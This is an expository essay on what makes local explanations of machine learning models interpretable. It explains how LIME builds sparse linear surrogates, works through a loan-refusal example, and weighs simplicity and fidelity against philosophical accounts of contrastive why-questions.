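# What makes a local explanation of a machine learning model interpretable

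## Local explanations and how LIME produces one

A local explanation tells someone why a machine learning model gave one particular output. Suppose a bank turns down a loan application after a model gives it a high refusal score. "Your debt is high and your job history is short, and both raised the score" would be a local explanation, since it concerns only that application. A global explanation describes how the model behaves on all possible inputs. A regulator may need that, but an applicant who read it might still have to work out which part applied to them.

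In the European Union, a person in this position can have a legal right to an answer. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian mobile phone operator that had refused a customer a contract. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The court ruled that the customer has a right to an explanation of how the decision was made, and that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision.

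Such an answer may be hard to give because many modern models are black boxes, meaning that people can observe their outputs but cannot follow their workings. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses two obstacles. Sometimes a company has an interest in guarding its trade secrets, and sometimes the model is too complex to follow, since the internal state of a modern algorithm can consist of millions of interdependent variables. Even someone who can read all the code and check every coefficient may find it very hard to see how a given prediction arose, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) observes. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats this as a problem for both financial institutions and their regulators.

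One response is a post hoc explanation, which leaves the model as it is and uses a separate procedure to explain its output afterwards. Often the procedure builds a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the black-box model's outputs and then used to explain it. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black-box model. Local fidelity concerns only inputs near the explained case, so a surrogate can have high local fidelity and still be badly wrong about other kinds of applicants.

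People who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind, as when the applicant asks why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it. That alternative is the foil, the Q in "why P rather than Q?". Another applicant might have a different foil and ask why the bank refused the loan rather than offering a smaller one. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), a guide to building surrogates from interchangeable parts, lists "Why class A?" and "Why class A and not B?" as different requests and advises builders to choose the type of surrogate to suit the request.

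### The procedure step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which became one of the most widely used ways to build a local surrogate. "Model-agnostic" means that the procedure needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so it works on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a scoring system on a vendor's server. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, still lists LIME among the standard tools.

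LIME first translates the case being explained into an interpretable representation, a set of terms that people can understand regardless of what the model computes with. A text classifier may compute with word embeddings, long lists of numbers that stand for words, but the explanation can use the presence or absence of a word. For a photograph, the terms are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. For a table of numbers, such as a loan application, the software by default divides each numerical column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data, so the applicant's exact debt becomes something like "debt in the top quarter". In every format, the result is a string of ones and zeros. The explained case is all ones because each of its own words, patches or ranges is present.

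The choice of terms limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A list of which image patches are present or absent cannot convey that the model responds to the tone of the whole picture.

LIME then makes many altered copies of the case by switching off some of the terms at random. Switching off a word means deleting it, and switching off a patch means painting it grey. In a table, it means replacing the applicant's value with one from another range. The tabular version picks a range for each column at random and then a value within that range. Garreau and von Luxburg stress that it does this for each column separately, even when two columns are highly correlated in the training data. Cickovic and Serafino mention loan amount and monthly repayment as a naturally correlated pair. The altered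 copies may therefore include a very large loan with a tiny repayment, a combination no real applicant would have.

LIME then converts each copy back into the model's input format and records the model's output. This step takes most of the computing time. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one by Google's Inception network, an image classifier. *lime package*, the documentation of the LIME software, lists defaults of 5,000 samples for tables and 1,000 for images.

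LIME gives each copy a weight that shrinks as its distance from the original application grows, because a copy that differs in one respect is better evidence about this refusal than a copy that differs in ten.

Finally, LIME fits a linear model, a weighted sum of the features, to the recorded outputs. The model is sparse, meaning that it uses few features. At most K of them get a nonzero weight. LIME shows the person those features and their weights, usually as a short bar chart. A positive weight means that the feature raises the output near this case, and a negative weight means that it lowers the output.

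Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives a small example. A deep decision tree classifies YouTube comments as spam or legitimate, and it gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. Of five copies with some words removed, the two that contain "channel!" still get 99%, while the three without it get 17%, regardless of which other words remain. LIME therefore gives "channel!" a large positive weight and the other listed words a weight of zero. For a legitimate comment from the same dataset, all the listed weights are zero because no deletion changes the predicted class.

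### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a surrogate that is readable and locally faithful at once, and they wrote the search for it as a single minimization:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\,\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the explained case and $f$ is the black-box model, so $f(x)$ is the model's output, for instance the refusal score. $G$ is the family of candidate surrogates, and $g$ is one of them. The function $\pi_x$ measures closeness to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ in the neighbourhood that $\pi_x$ defines, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how complex $g$ is. "Arg min" means the $g$ that minimises the sum of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega(g)$, and that surrogate is the explanation, $\xi(x)$.

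The formula leaves a good deal open. It would cover decision trees, with depth as the measure of complexity, as well as linear models. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues built and tested, $G$ contains linear models only, and the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i')\bigr)^2$$

$N$ is the number of altered copies. Copy $i$ is written as $z_i$ in the model's own format and as $z_i'$ in ones and zeros. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's, multiplies the result by the copy's weight, and adds it to the total. An error on a copy close to the applicant therefore adds more to the total than an equal error on a distant one. A low total means high local fidelity.

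The weights come from an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D(x,z)$ is the distance between the case and a copy $z$. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers. For images, they suggest straight-line distance. The weight is 1 at distance zero and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The user chooses the width $\sigma$, which sets how fast the weight falls, and a different choice can change the explanation.

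The complexity term is blunt:

$$\Omega(g)=\infty\cdot\mathbb{1}\bigl[\lVert w_g\rVert_0>K\bigr]$$

The symbol $w_g$ stands for the surrogate's list of weights, and $\lVert w_g\rVert_0$ for the number of nonzero weights. The expression $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A surrogate with more than K features therefore receives an infinite penalty, and any other receives none. The user fixes K beforehand and LIME looks for the best fit within that limit, so the formula makes no gradual trade between accuracy and simplicity. Raising K can only improve the best achievable fit, but it makes the list longer to read. Ribeiro and colleagues kept K constant within each experiment, using, for example, ten features in their simulations and six words when they asked people to choose between two classifiers.

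An exact search for the best K features is too slow in general because the number of combinations grows so quickly, so Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation. They select K features with Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and so drives many to exactly zero, and then refit the weights of the selected features by ordinary least squares. The current software has other options. By default, it adds features one at a time when K is six or less, and it fits the final weights with ridge regression, which shrinks them slightly. Garreau and von Luxburg found that this shrinkage is negligible under the default settings for tabular data.

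In their 2016 formula, Ribeiro and colleagues write the surrogate as a weighted sum of the features, with no intercept. Garreau and von Luxburg analyse a version that includes an intercept, which is the constant the surrogate returns when all the other terms are zero. The LIME software also fits an intercept.

### The loan refusal worked through

Two factors count against the applicant: high debt and a short job history. The interpretable representation has one term for each, "debt" and "history". A term is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if LIME has replaced it with moderate debt or a long job history. The model's refusal score is 0.9 with both factors, 0.2 with either one alone and 0.1 with neither. A score of 0.5 or more means refusal.

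With two terms there are only four variants, so random sampling is unnecessary and the sum can include each variant once. If each removed factor halves a variant's weight, the unchanged application has weight 1, the two variants with one factor removed have weight 0.5 each, and the variant with both removed has weight 0.25. The exponential kernel produces these weights if $D^2$ is the number of removed factors and $\sigma^2 = 1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$.

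Take first K = 2, which allows both factors. The surrogate has the form $g = b + w_1\cdot\text{debt} + w_2\cdot\text{history}$. The model treats the two factors alike, and so do the weights, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ must come out equal. Call both of them $w$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=1\,(0.9-b-2w)^2+2\cdot 0.5\,(0.2-b-w)^2+0.25\,(0.1-b)^2$$

At the minimum the derivatives with respect to $b$ and $w$ are both zero, which gives two equations:

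$$2.25\,b+3\,w=1.125 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3\,b+5\,w=2$$

Their solution is $w = 0.5$ and $b = -1/6$, or about −0.17. The surrogate is

$$g=-0.17+0.5\cdot\text{debt}+0.5\cdot\text{history}$$

The closed formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derived for tabular LIME gives the same numbers when each feature has two ranges.

Suppose K = 1, so the surrogate can keep only one factor, and it keeps debt. With a single yes-or-no term, the least-squares fit for each group is that group's weighted average score. The average is (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.667 where debt is high and (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 0.75 = 0.167 where it is not. The surrogate is therefore $0.17 + 0.5\cdot\text{debt}$. The table compares both surrogates with the model.

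| Variant | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate, K = 2 | Weighted squared error | Surrogate, K = 1 | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt and short history | 0.9 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.0044 | 0.667 | 0.0544 |
| High debt only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.0089 | 0.667 | 0.1089 |
| Short history only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.0089 | 0.167 | 0.0006 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.167 | 0.0178 | 0.167 | 0.0011 |
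| Total | | | | 0.04 | | 0.165 |

For the applicant, who has both factors, the surrogate's score of 0.83 is close to the model's 0.9. The surrogate becomes less accurate as the variants become less like the application, and its score for someone with neither factor is negative. Its scores still fall on the correct side of 0.5 in all four variants.

Sokol and colleagues describe a weight in tabular LIME as the effect of having a value inside the given range compared with having it outside. In this model, the effect of high debt depends on job history. High debt raises the score by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, for a person with a short job history, but by 0.1 for a person with a long one. The surrogate can give debt only one weight, and 0.5 is the average of the two effects, with the first counted twice as much because it applies to variants closer to the applicant.

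With K = 1, the total error rises from 0.04 to 0.165. The software reports fit as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. R² drops from 0.86 to 0.43 on these weighted variants. The surrogate also now gets one of the four decisions wrong. It gives an applicant with high debt and a long job history a score of 0.67, which means refusal, while the model gives 0.2 and the bank would approve.

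A surrogate that keeps history instead of debt has the same intercept, weight and error, so the choice between them is arbitrary and may depend on column order or sampling noise. Two applicants in identical positions might be given different reasons, one debt and the other a short job history. The remaining weight stays at 0.5, so it doesn't show that a factor is missing. The omitted factor's average contribution moves into the intercept, which rises from −0.17 to 0.17, but people who receive a LIME explanation seldom look at the intercept.

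### Other kinds of local explanation

LIME belongs to a family of methods that give each feature a number, its share of the credit or blame for one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys this family. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced its other prominent member, SHAP, which divides the prediction using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. Each feature's share is the average of what it adds to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. In the loan case, if we start from the score of 0.1 with neither factor, high debt adds 0.1 when it is added first and 0.7 when it is added second, so its share is 0.4. History's share is also 0.4, and 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 equals the model's score of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's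 regression yields these shares if we drop the complexity penalty and replace the exponential kernel with a specific alternative.

An anchor is a rule rather than a set of weights. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define it as a set of conditions that are enough, with high probability, for the model to give the same prediction whatever the other features are. One of their anchors, for a model that predicts which loans will go bad, is a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For the refused applicant, the anchor would be "high debt and short job history", because neither condition alone is enough to determine the outcome.

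A counterfactual explanation states what the output would have been had the input been different. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused their loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it at £45,000. They prefer counterfactuals that change as little as possible, but add that several different ones may help a person more than the smallest one alone. The applicant with high debt and a short job history has two counterfactuals of equal size. With either moderate debt or a longer job history, the score would have been 0.2 and the bank would have approved the loan.

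## The view that a simple and locally accurate surrogate is enough

Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME around two requirements they call essential: people must be able to understand an explanation, and it must match the model near the explained case. They also want a method that works on any model, and a way to choose several cases whose explanations together give a picture of the whole model. But simplicity and local accuracy are enough for selecting a surrogate, because the selection formula contains only a term for misfit and a term for complexity. Whether the explanation fits what a loan applicant already believes, or addresses the alternative the applicant has in mind, does not affect which surrogate LIME returns.

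On this view, explaining a prediction means presenting words or images that give people a "qualitative understanding" of how parts of the input relate to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then compare the list with medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction.

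On this view, an explanation can leave out most of the model and still be useful, as long as it lets someone who knows the subject notice when something is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader with no knowledge of machine learning could see this explanation and doubt that the classifier would work on other texts.

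Ribeiro and colleagues require only local accuracy because they think a stronger requirement usually can't be met. A completely faithful explanation would often have to be a complete description of the model, which nobody could read.

### Why complexity is not the same as interpretability

Ribeiro and colleagues do not consider linear models inherently interpretable. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, a person cannot understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Interpretability also depends on the audience. A machine learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features.

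For this reason, Ribeiro and colleagues define Ω as a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability". A program can count nonzero weights or the levels of a decision tree whoever the reader is, but the count doesn't show whether that reader will understand the result. Whoever sets the limit K has to judge that, and Ribeiro and colleagues say K could be as large as the user can handle.

Counting features also doesn't show whether they mean anything to a reader. Six words and six coordinates of a word embedding have the same Ω, but only the words are meaningful to a reader. LIME therefore separates the model's features from the terms of the explanation. This also lets developers use whatever model the task needs, because only the surrogate has to be small. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a directly readable model with five to ten features would be unsuitable for text.

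### Which kinds of transparency the surrogate has

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objects that researchers often call models interpretable without saying what they mean. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc interpretation, which may give people useful information without revealing how the model works.

Simulatability means that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton thinks Ribeiro and colleagues adopt this notion. The loan surrogate with two factors is simulatable, since anyone can add −0.17, 0.5 and 0.5 to get 0.83, but a linear surrogate with a thousand features would not be. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. *Interpretable ML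 Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, still limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. LIME's terms are meant to satisfy this, and "debt in the top quarter" does, but it is less clear that the weights do. Lipton points out that in an ordinary regression, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also warn that weights become poor guides to each feature's contribution when the features are correlated.

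LIME's tabular version avoids some of this trouble because it varies each column separately, which is why the weight on debt in the loan example did not change when history dropped out of the surrogate. But varying columns separately also produces the unrealistic applicants described earlier. And a weight can be clear as part of the surrogate but describe the model badly. For example, the 0.5 weight on debt is an average, and no applicant's score changes by 0.5 when their debt changes.

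Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton notes that training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution. LIME's last step fits a linear model, but the random sampling before it can make two runs give different results. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three forms of transparency as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. LIME is an exception under Lipton's definitions, because its surrogate may be easy to simulate even though another run could produce a different one.

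The surrogate is transparent, but the bank's model remains as opaque as before, so Lipton places LIME among the post hoc methods. He warns that these methods can produce plausible but misleading explanations, especially when designers tune them to please people, and asks researchers to state a clear objective and show that their method meets it. The case for using LIME's surrogate to learn about the model depends on local fidelity.

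### Longer lists of criteria

Other computer scientists have drawn up much longer lists. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) propose a standard form with 36 entries, covering what a method can be applied to, how people interact with it, how usable and safe its explanations are, and how its developers validated it. The form lists simplicity as parsimony and accuracy as soundness, the degree to which an explanation is true to the model. A separate entry, completeness, is how well an explanation generalizes to other cases.

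Sokol and Flach filled in the form for LIME. They recommend measuring soundness in three places: near the explained case, near the closest point where the model's decision changes, and across the whole dataset. The second would matter to a refused applicant who wants to know what happens at the border between refusal and approval. Many of the other entries are negative. LIME's explanations are not complete, causal or adapted to what users already believe, and users cannot personalise them. LIME is designed to favour soundness over completeness, but Sokol and Flach cite research by Kulesza and colleagues that favours completeness when a designer must choose. They add that others think the choice depends on the application.

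*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 and identified twelve properties. The table gives one common or possible test for each property and what an evaluator needs to run it.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a test | Needed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | The explanation is short | Count the features | Explanation alone |
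| Covariate complexity | Its terms make sense to people | Compare the terms with labelled concepts | Explanation and labels |
| Correctness | It is true to the model | Explain a readable model and compare | Model |
| Completeness | It covers the model's behaviour | Compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's | Model |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Explain two models with the same outputs | Model |
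| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Alter the input slightly and explain again | Model |
| Contrastivity | It distinguishes one outcome from another | Compare the explanations of two classes | Model |
| Confidence | It states how certain it is | Compare stated uncertainty with changes in output | Model |
| Composition | Its format is clear | Ask people to compare formats | People |
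| Context | It suits the user's needs | Ask people how useful it is | People |
| Coherence | It fits what people already know | Ask people how reasonable it seems | People |
| Controllability | The user can influence it | Measure improvement after feedback | People |

LIME's objective covers compactness and one part of completeness, the match between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. Nauta and colleagues insist that this match does not measure correctness, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, but Sokol and Flach suggest comparing outputs to measure how truthful an explanation is. The disagreement depends on what an explanation should be true to. Ribeiro and colleagues ask that it correspond to how the model behaves near the case, and matching outputs are direct evidence of that. They are much weaker evidence about the process that produced the behaviour,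 and a person who asks for the bank's reasons may well expect to hear about that process.

An explanation can also be correct without being coherent. Nauta and colleagues give the example of an image classifier, taken from one of LIME's tests with people, that relies on snow to tell wolves from huskies. An explanation that highlights the snow looks wrong to anyone who expects the animal to be highlighted, but it correctly shows what the classifier relies on.

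Recent work has reorganized these lists. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) grouped the measures in 362 publications into 41 types and reduced the desired properties to seven. They also sorted the measures by what an evaluator must have or do. These requirements range from looking at the explanation alone, to observing the model, to altering its inputs, to altering the model itself or setting up a case with a known answer. Measures of an explanation's size appear in 51 of the publications, comparisons of a surrogate's outputs with the model's in 34, and checks against a readable model in only 12. The survey leaves out tests with people, though they call these the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help.

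*EXCODER* (2026), a study of time series classifiers, applies five of the twelve properties: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. It measures coherence by how much different explanation methods agree, but several methods could agree on an explanation that a user cannot make sense of.

### Tests with simulated users

Besides comparing outputs, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations identified the words a model used, starting with models whose workings they already knew. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree on 1,600 from each set to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and held back the other 400 for testing. Neither model used more than ten words for any one review, so the researchers knew which words mattered. They then treated each model as a black box, used LIME to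 produce ten-word explanations, and measured the share of the important words that each explanation recovered.

LIME recovered more than 90% of the important words on average for both models and both sets of reviews. "Why Should I Trust You?" also tested a greedy method that removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. That method did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. A third method, Parzen, which approximates the whole classifier with a smooth function and picks the words to which that function is most sensitive, also recovered fewer important words than LIME.

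This is better evidence of correctness than a match between outputs, because the researchers could check the answer. But the conditions favoured LIME. The models computed with the same words that the explanations used, so LIME did not have to translate the models' features into words. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum into a probability, which suits a linear surrogate. The score also counted only the important words that LIME found, so it did not penalise including words the model ignored or getting the weights wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues found no known-answer tests for surrogates themselves, probably because several equivalent surrogates may exist, as in the loan example with K = 1, where debt and history fit equally well.

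The second test measured whether explanations could show which predictions were trustworthy. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features from the review. The simulated user saw only the explanation, removed any marked features from it, and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's output changed. The score was F1, which combines the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted.

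Across four kinds of model and both sets of reviews, LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100. Parzen scored between 81.7 and 94.3, the greedy method between 45.0 and 58.1, and a random choice of features below 15. LIME's lead over Parzen was only about two points on random forests. The greedy method was also judged by a harsher rule. Because it gives no weights, its simulated user distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained a marked feature.

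In the third test, the simulated user had to choose between two random forests. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that were linked to the right answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They kept pairs of forests whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%, so the user could not identify the better forest from validation accuracy. The simulated user looked at explanations of a few reviews, marked any artificial features that appeared, and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's. LIME did better still when an algorithm picked a varied set of reviews to explain than when the reviews were picked at random.

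These simulated users never misread a weight, overlook a word or lose patience. The second and third tests therefore show that LIME's explanations contain information useful for these tasks, but not that a person could extract it. Ribeiro and colleagues examined that in separate tests with people.

### Drawbacks that Ribeiro and colleagues admit

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They reply that LIME can estimate fidelity on the altered copies and show the user this estimate. The estimate could also help in choosing a different kind of surrogate, which they left for future work. In the loan example, a decision tree that splits first on debt and then on job history would reproduce all four scores exactly, and most people could still read it.

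Showing users a surrogate's fit score helps only if they know how to judge it. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures come with a clear threshold for a good explanation. An applicant who learns that the linear surrogate's R² is 0.86 cannot tell from that number whether what the surrogate misses matters to the refusal.

The other drawback they admit is that the chosen terms may be unable to express what the model does, as with the classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". A fidelity estimate may not reveal this problem, because LIME computes it on copies of the photograph that differ only in which patches are grey, and every visible patch is still sepia. A surrogate could match the model's output on nearly all of those copies without any term for the tone. To discover that the model relies on the tone, someone would have to suspect it and test copies in other colours.

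## The view that an explanation must answer a contrastive why-question

A surrogate can be short, readable and a close approximation of the model without giving the applicant the information they wanted. Many philosophers treat an explanation as an answer to a why-question. If they are right, nobody can judge an explanation without knowing the question it is meant to answer, and LIME generates explanations without being given a question.

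### What an answer must contain

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out the structure of contrastive why-questions in 1980. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, thinks van Fraassen's theory was probably the first to emphasise contrast. In an example Räz adapts, someone who asks why Adam ate the apple, stressing *Adam*, may accept the answer that nobody else was there. If they stress *apple*, a better answer is that there was also pie, but Adam is watching his diet.

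Van Fraassen divides a why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact that the asker wants explained, here that the bank refused the loan. The contrast class contains the topic and its alternatives, such as approving the loan or offering a smaller one, and only the topic came true. The relevance relation determines what kind of fact can count as an answer. One applicant may want to know which entries on the form the score depended on, and another may want to know the bank's business reasons for using such a model. An answer then has the form "the topic, in contrast to the other members of the class, because A", where A is true and stands in the relevance relation to the topic and its alternatives. Müller, Toborek and colleagues report in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI* that other researchers have turned the relevance relation into a specification that a user gives to an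 explanation method.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that this gives the asker too much freedom. If any relation will do, the position of the planets at the applicant's birth could explain the refusal. Räz accepts that explanations depend on context, but holds that once someone has asked which nearby inputs would flip a prediction, the answer must depend on where the model's output actually flips, regardless of what the asker wants to hear.

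The philosopher of science Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) said that an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller (2017) illustrates this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* with Elizabeth, who opened a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a bad answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action equally well.

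Peter Lipton also thought that contrastive questions are usually easier to answer than plain ones. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. We can explain why it labelled one a beetle rather than a spider by saying that the animal has six legs, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. But bees also have six legs, so this would not explain why the program labelled it a beetle rather than a bee.

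James Woodward's account, from 2003, asks for more than a difference. An explanation must let someone work out what would have happened had things been different. Suppose the outcome $Y$ took the value $y$ when the input $X$ had the value $x$. An explanation consists of the statement that $X = x$ and a generalization $G$ linking changes in $X$ to changes in $Y$, such that

$$G(x)=y \qquad\text{and}\qquad G(x')=y'\neq y \quad\text{for some } x'\neq x$$

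Both the explanation and the statement of the outcome must be at least approximately true, and $G$ must correctly give the value $Y$ would take if someone intervened to set $X$ to $x'$. An intervention changes $X$ without disturbing the other things that affect $Y$. Such an explanation is contrastive because $y'$ is an outcome that did not occur.

Woodward's condition excludes some arguments that look like explanations. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) repeats a standard example. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones takes them regularly, so he avoids pregnancy. The deduction is valid and its premises may be true, but it explains nothing. It fails Woodward's condition because Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills either.

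### How the idea reached machine learning

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He found that explanations are contrastive, even when people do not state the foil. They are also selected, because people pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite number and do not expect the rest. Finally, they are social, because the explainer fits them to what the other person seems to believe, often in a conversation.

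Miller cites research suggesting that people ask why an event happened when they find it abnormal or unexpected. The event they expected is then the foil, which makes the first finding easier to accept.

LIME also selects features, keeping at most K of them. But it chooses them for how well they reproduce the model's outputs near the case, and a feature that does this well can still be irrelevant to the foil the applicant has in mind.

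Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe a surrogate as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. Its user can try out changes, see what the surrogate predicts, and so construct an answer to a contrastive question. This is valuable to a developer who knows where the surrogate stops being reliable. For a refused applicant, it may be more work than necessary, and misleading if they don't know its limits. Mittelstadt's later handbook chapter, *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, also treats approximation models as tools from which people can derive explanatory statements, and regards those statements, rather than the models, as the explanations.

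Mittelstadt and colleagues also found an unstated contrast inside LIME. The procedure switches a feature off to measure its contribution, and they ask "the contribution compared to what?" For a word in a document, the natural comparison is the same document without the word. But a loan model needs a salary as input, so the comparison has to be with another salary, and it is unclear which. Images have the same problem. If the method paints patches grey, patches that were already grey seem to have no effect. If it blurs them, colour seems not to matter, because blurring removes texture but keeps colour.

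A contrastive explanation involves two contrasts, one between outcomes and one between inputs. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, combines them in a single format, where this input rather than that one explains this output rather than that one. Buijsman adopts Woodward's definition for machine learning and objects that LIME and SHAP do not let users specify a contrast class. These methods often use the model's average output as an implicit contrast.

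Buijsman then asks what makes one explanation better, or deeper, than another. Broadly, a deeper explanation correctly answers more questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. Abstract terms help. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "because the object was red" is better than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers crimson objects. But a term can be too abstract. "Because the object was stimulating", where stimulating things include red objects, food and a tickle on the chin, covers even more cases but explains less. Buijsman therefore also wants explanations to be specific, leaving out whatever is irrelevant to the contrast. By this standard, "debt in the top quarter" is a better term than an exact sum of money, and "a poor financial profile" is probably a worse one.

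Breadth and accuracy also add depth. Buijsman's example of breadth is a classifier that recognises a fish, the tench, by detecting human fingers, because anglers hold the fish up in nearly all the training pictures. The explanation that models use irrelevant features correlated with the right answer also applies to many other models. A LIME surrogate has little breadth because it describes one model near one case. Narrowing a claim can make it more accurate. If only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease, "high levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" is a better explanation than the same sentence about cholesterol in general, even for a patient to whom both apply.

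### LIME and the refused applicant

The applicant with high debt and a short job history will most likely ask why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it. The two-factor surrogate from the loan example was

$$g=-0.17+0.5\cdot\text{debt}+0.5\cdot\text{history}$$

A reader can work out a correct answer from the explanation. Removing either factor lowers the surrogate's score from 0.83 to 0.33, below the bank's 0.5 threshold for refusal, and would also reverse the model's actual decision.

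The applicant has to work that out, though, and the usual display makes it hard. LIME shows two bars of equal length. It would also show two equal bars for a bank whose much harsher model refuses anyone with either factor. Suppose that model's score is 0.9 with both factors, 0.8 with one and 0.1 with neither. Fitting the surrogate to the altered copies with the same weights gives $0.37+0.3\cdot\text{debt}+0.3\cdot\text{history}$.

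| | First bank | Harsher bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score with both factors, one, neither | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Weights that LIME displays | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Surrogate's score after one change | 0.33 (approve) | 0.67 (refuse) |
| What would reverse the refusal | Either change | Both changes together |

Miller describes this as the difference between multiple necessary causes, as at the first bank, where the refusal needed both factors, and multiple sufficient causes, as at the harsher bank, where either was enough. An applicant who knows that the threshold is 0.5 can tell the two cases apart by subtracting one bar from the model's score of 0.9, which leaves 0.4 at the first bank and 0.6 at the harsher one. But the applicant has to think of doing the subtraction.

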